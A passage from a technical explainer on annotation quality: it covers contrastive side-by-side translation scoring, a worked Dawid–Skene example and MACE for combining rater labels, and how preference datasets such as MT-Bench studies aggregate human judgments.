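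*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) extended side-by-side annotation to as many as four translations. Professional translators marked errors in ten English-to-Japanese translations of the same texts and scored them in steps of 5 points, with a written description of each quality level. Showing three translations at once was fastest, cutting the time per segment by 31%, and showing four took slightly longer. A stronger translation on the same screen lowered a score by about half a point on average, which is small compared with most differences between systems.

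The gain in agreement is less certain. The average gap between two raters' scores fell by 15%, but the gap between the best and worst systems' averages also shrank by 17%, from 22.4 to 18.7 points, so raters may just have spread their scores less. Raters did not become more consistent with themselves, and the rankings' stability hardly changed. The time saved is a stronger argument for the format, which WMT26 adopted for its gold labels.

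### Combining labels with a statistical model

A majority vote counts a careful rater and a careless one equally. The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, estimates how accurate each rater is and weights their labels accordingly, even when no correct labels are known in advance.

Suppose three raters each choose the better response, A or B, in 100 pairs. They all agree on 60. Rater 1 disagrees with the other two on 5 pairs, Rater 2 on 10 and Rater 3 on 25. For simplicity, assume A and B are equally common and equally easy to recognise.

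1. Start with the majority verdicts. Raters 1, 2 and 3 match them on 95%, 90% and 75% of pairs, which gives a first estimate of their accuracy.
2. Use these accuracies to calculate the probability of each answer. If Rater 1 chooses A and the others choose B, the weight for A is 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.25, or 0.024, and the weight for B is 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.75, or 0.034. B therefore has a probability of 59%.
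3. Recalculate each rater's accuracy, counting every possible answer in proportion to its probability. Rater 1 rises slightly to 95.2%, while Rater 2 falls to 88.8% and Rater 3 to 71.9%.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing, at about 98%, 86% and 71%.

| Labels | Pairs | Final probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| All agree | 60 | Over 99% |
| Rater 3 disagrees | 25 | 99% |
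| Rater 2 disagrees | 10 | 96% |
| Rater 1 disagrees | 5 | 21% |

The model gives Rater 1's label a higher probability than the label from the other two raters. The full method replaces each rater's accuracy with a table of probabilities, such as how often the rater calls a tie when A is better. This lets it correct for a rater who is too strict or calls ties too often.

MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) uses a simpler model, in which a rater either knows the right answer and gives it or picks a label by habit, regardless of the item. If the three raters guess by tossing a coin, their accuracies imply that they know the answer 97%, 72% and 41% of the time. This model suits crowd work in which some people always click the left button, but it works less well for careful raters with a consistent misunderstanding, because their errors depend on the item.

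Both methods estimate accuracy from agreement, so they fail when raters share errors. If Rater 3 were the only one who checked links and were always right, Raters 1 and 2 would be right on only 70 and 65 of the same 100 pairs. The model would still give Rater 3 the lowest estimated accuracy. It would also count a reasonable minority preference as an error, because it assumes that every pair has one correct answer.

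Having too few labels also makes it hard to judge raters or combine their labels. If a rater is right on four out of five items, their true accuracy could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. With only two raters, you can't tell from their disagreements which one is better, and with one label per item, you can't combine labels at all.

### What preference datasets use

*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) tested aggregation on human preferences from MT-Bench. Its method estimates rater accuracy as Dawid–Skene does, but keeps the probability of each label instead of choosing one. In the example, an answer backed only by Rater 1 would get 0.79 of a point. Across repeatedly drawn subsets of the 65 raters, this method ranked the six chatbots most consistently, followed by Dawid–Skene and then majority voting.

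MT-Bench has no correct answers, so the researchers couldn't check whether the more consistent ranking was also more accurate. They also turned each vote between two responses into a label for each response, so the labels for one response seem to combine comparisons with different opponents. The model could then count the effect of a change of opponent as rater error.

In simulations with known answers, Dawid–Skene recovered quality most accurately, and majority voting did much worse when up to 40% of raters were adversarial. Even so, every method ranked more than 98.8% of system pairs correctly. On two real datasets with only two systems each, all methods gave perfectly stable rankings, and on a small medical dataset, majority voting was slightly more stable than the new method. Modelling raters therefore seems most useful when they differ greatly and each has labelled many items.

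Preference datasets have mostly used simpler methods. Many have only one label per pair, and HelpSteer2-Preference kept the three most similar labels. InstructGPT's raters ranked several responses at once, much as in contrastive annotation, but the project did not test whether this made their labels more reliable. The clearest evidence of better labels still comes from the Skywork-Reward-V2 experiment, which gave raters search tools and a strict protocol. This changed what raters could find out about each response, which extra votes or a model of the raters cannot do.
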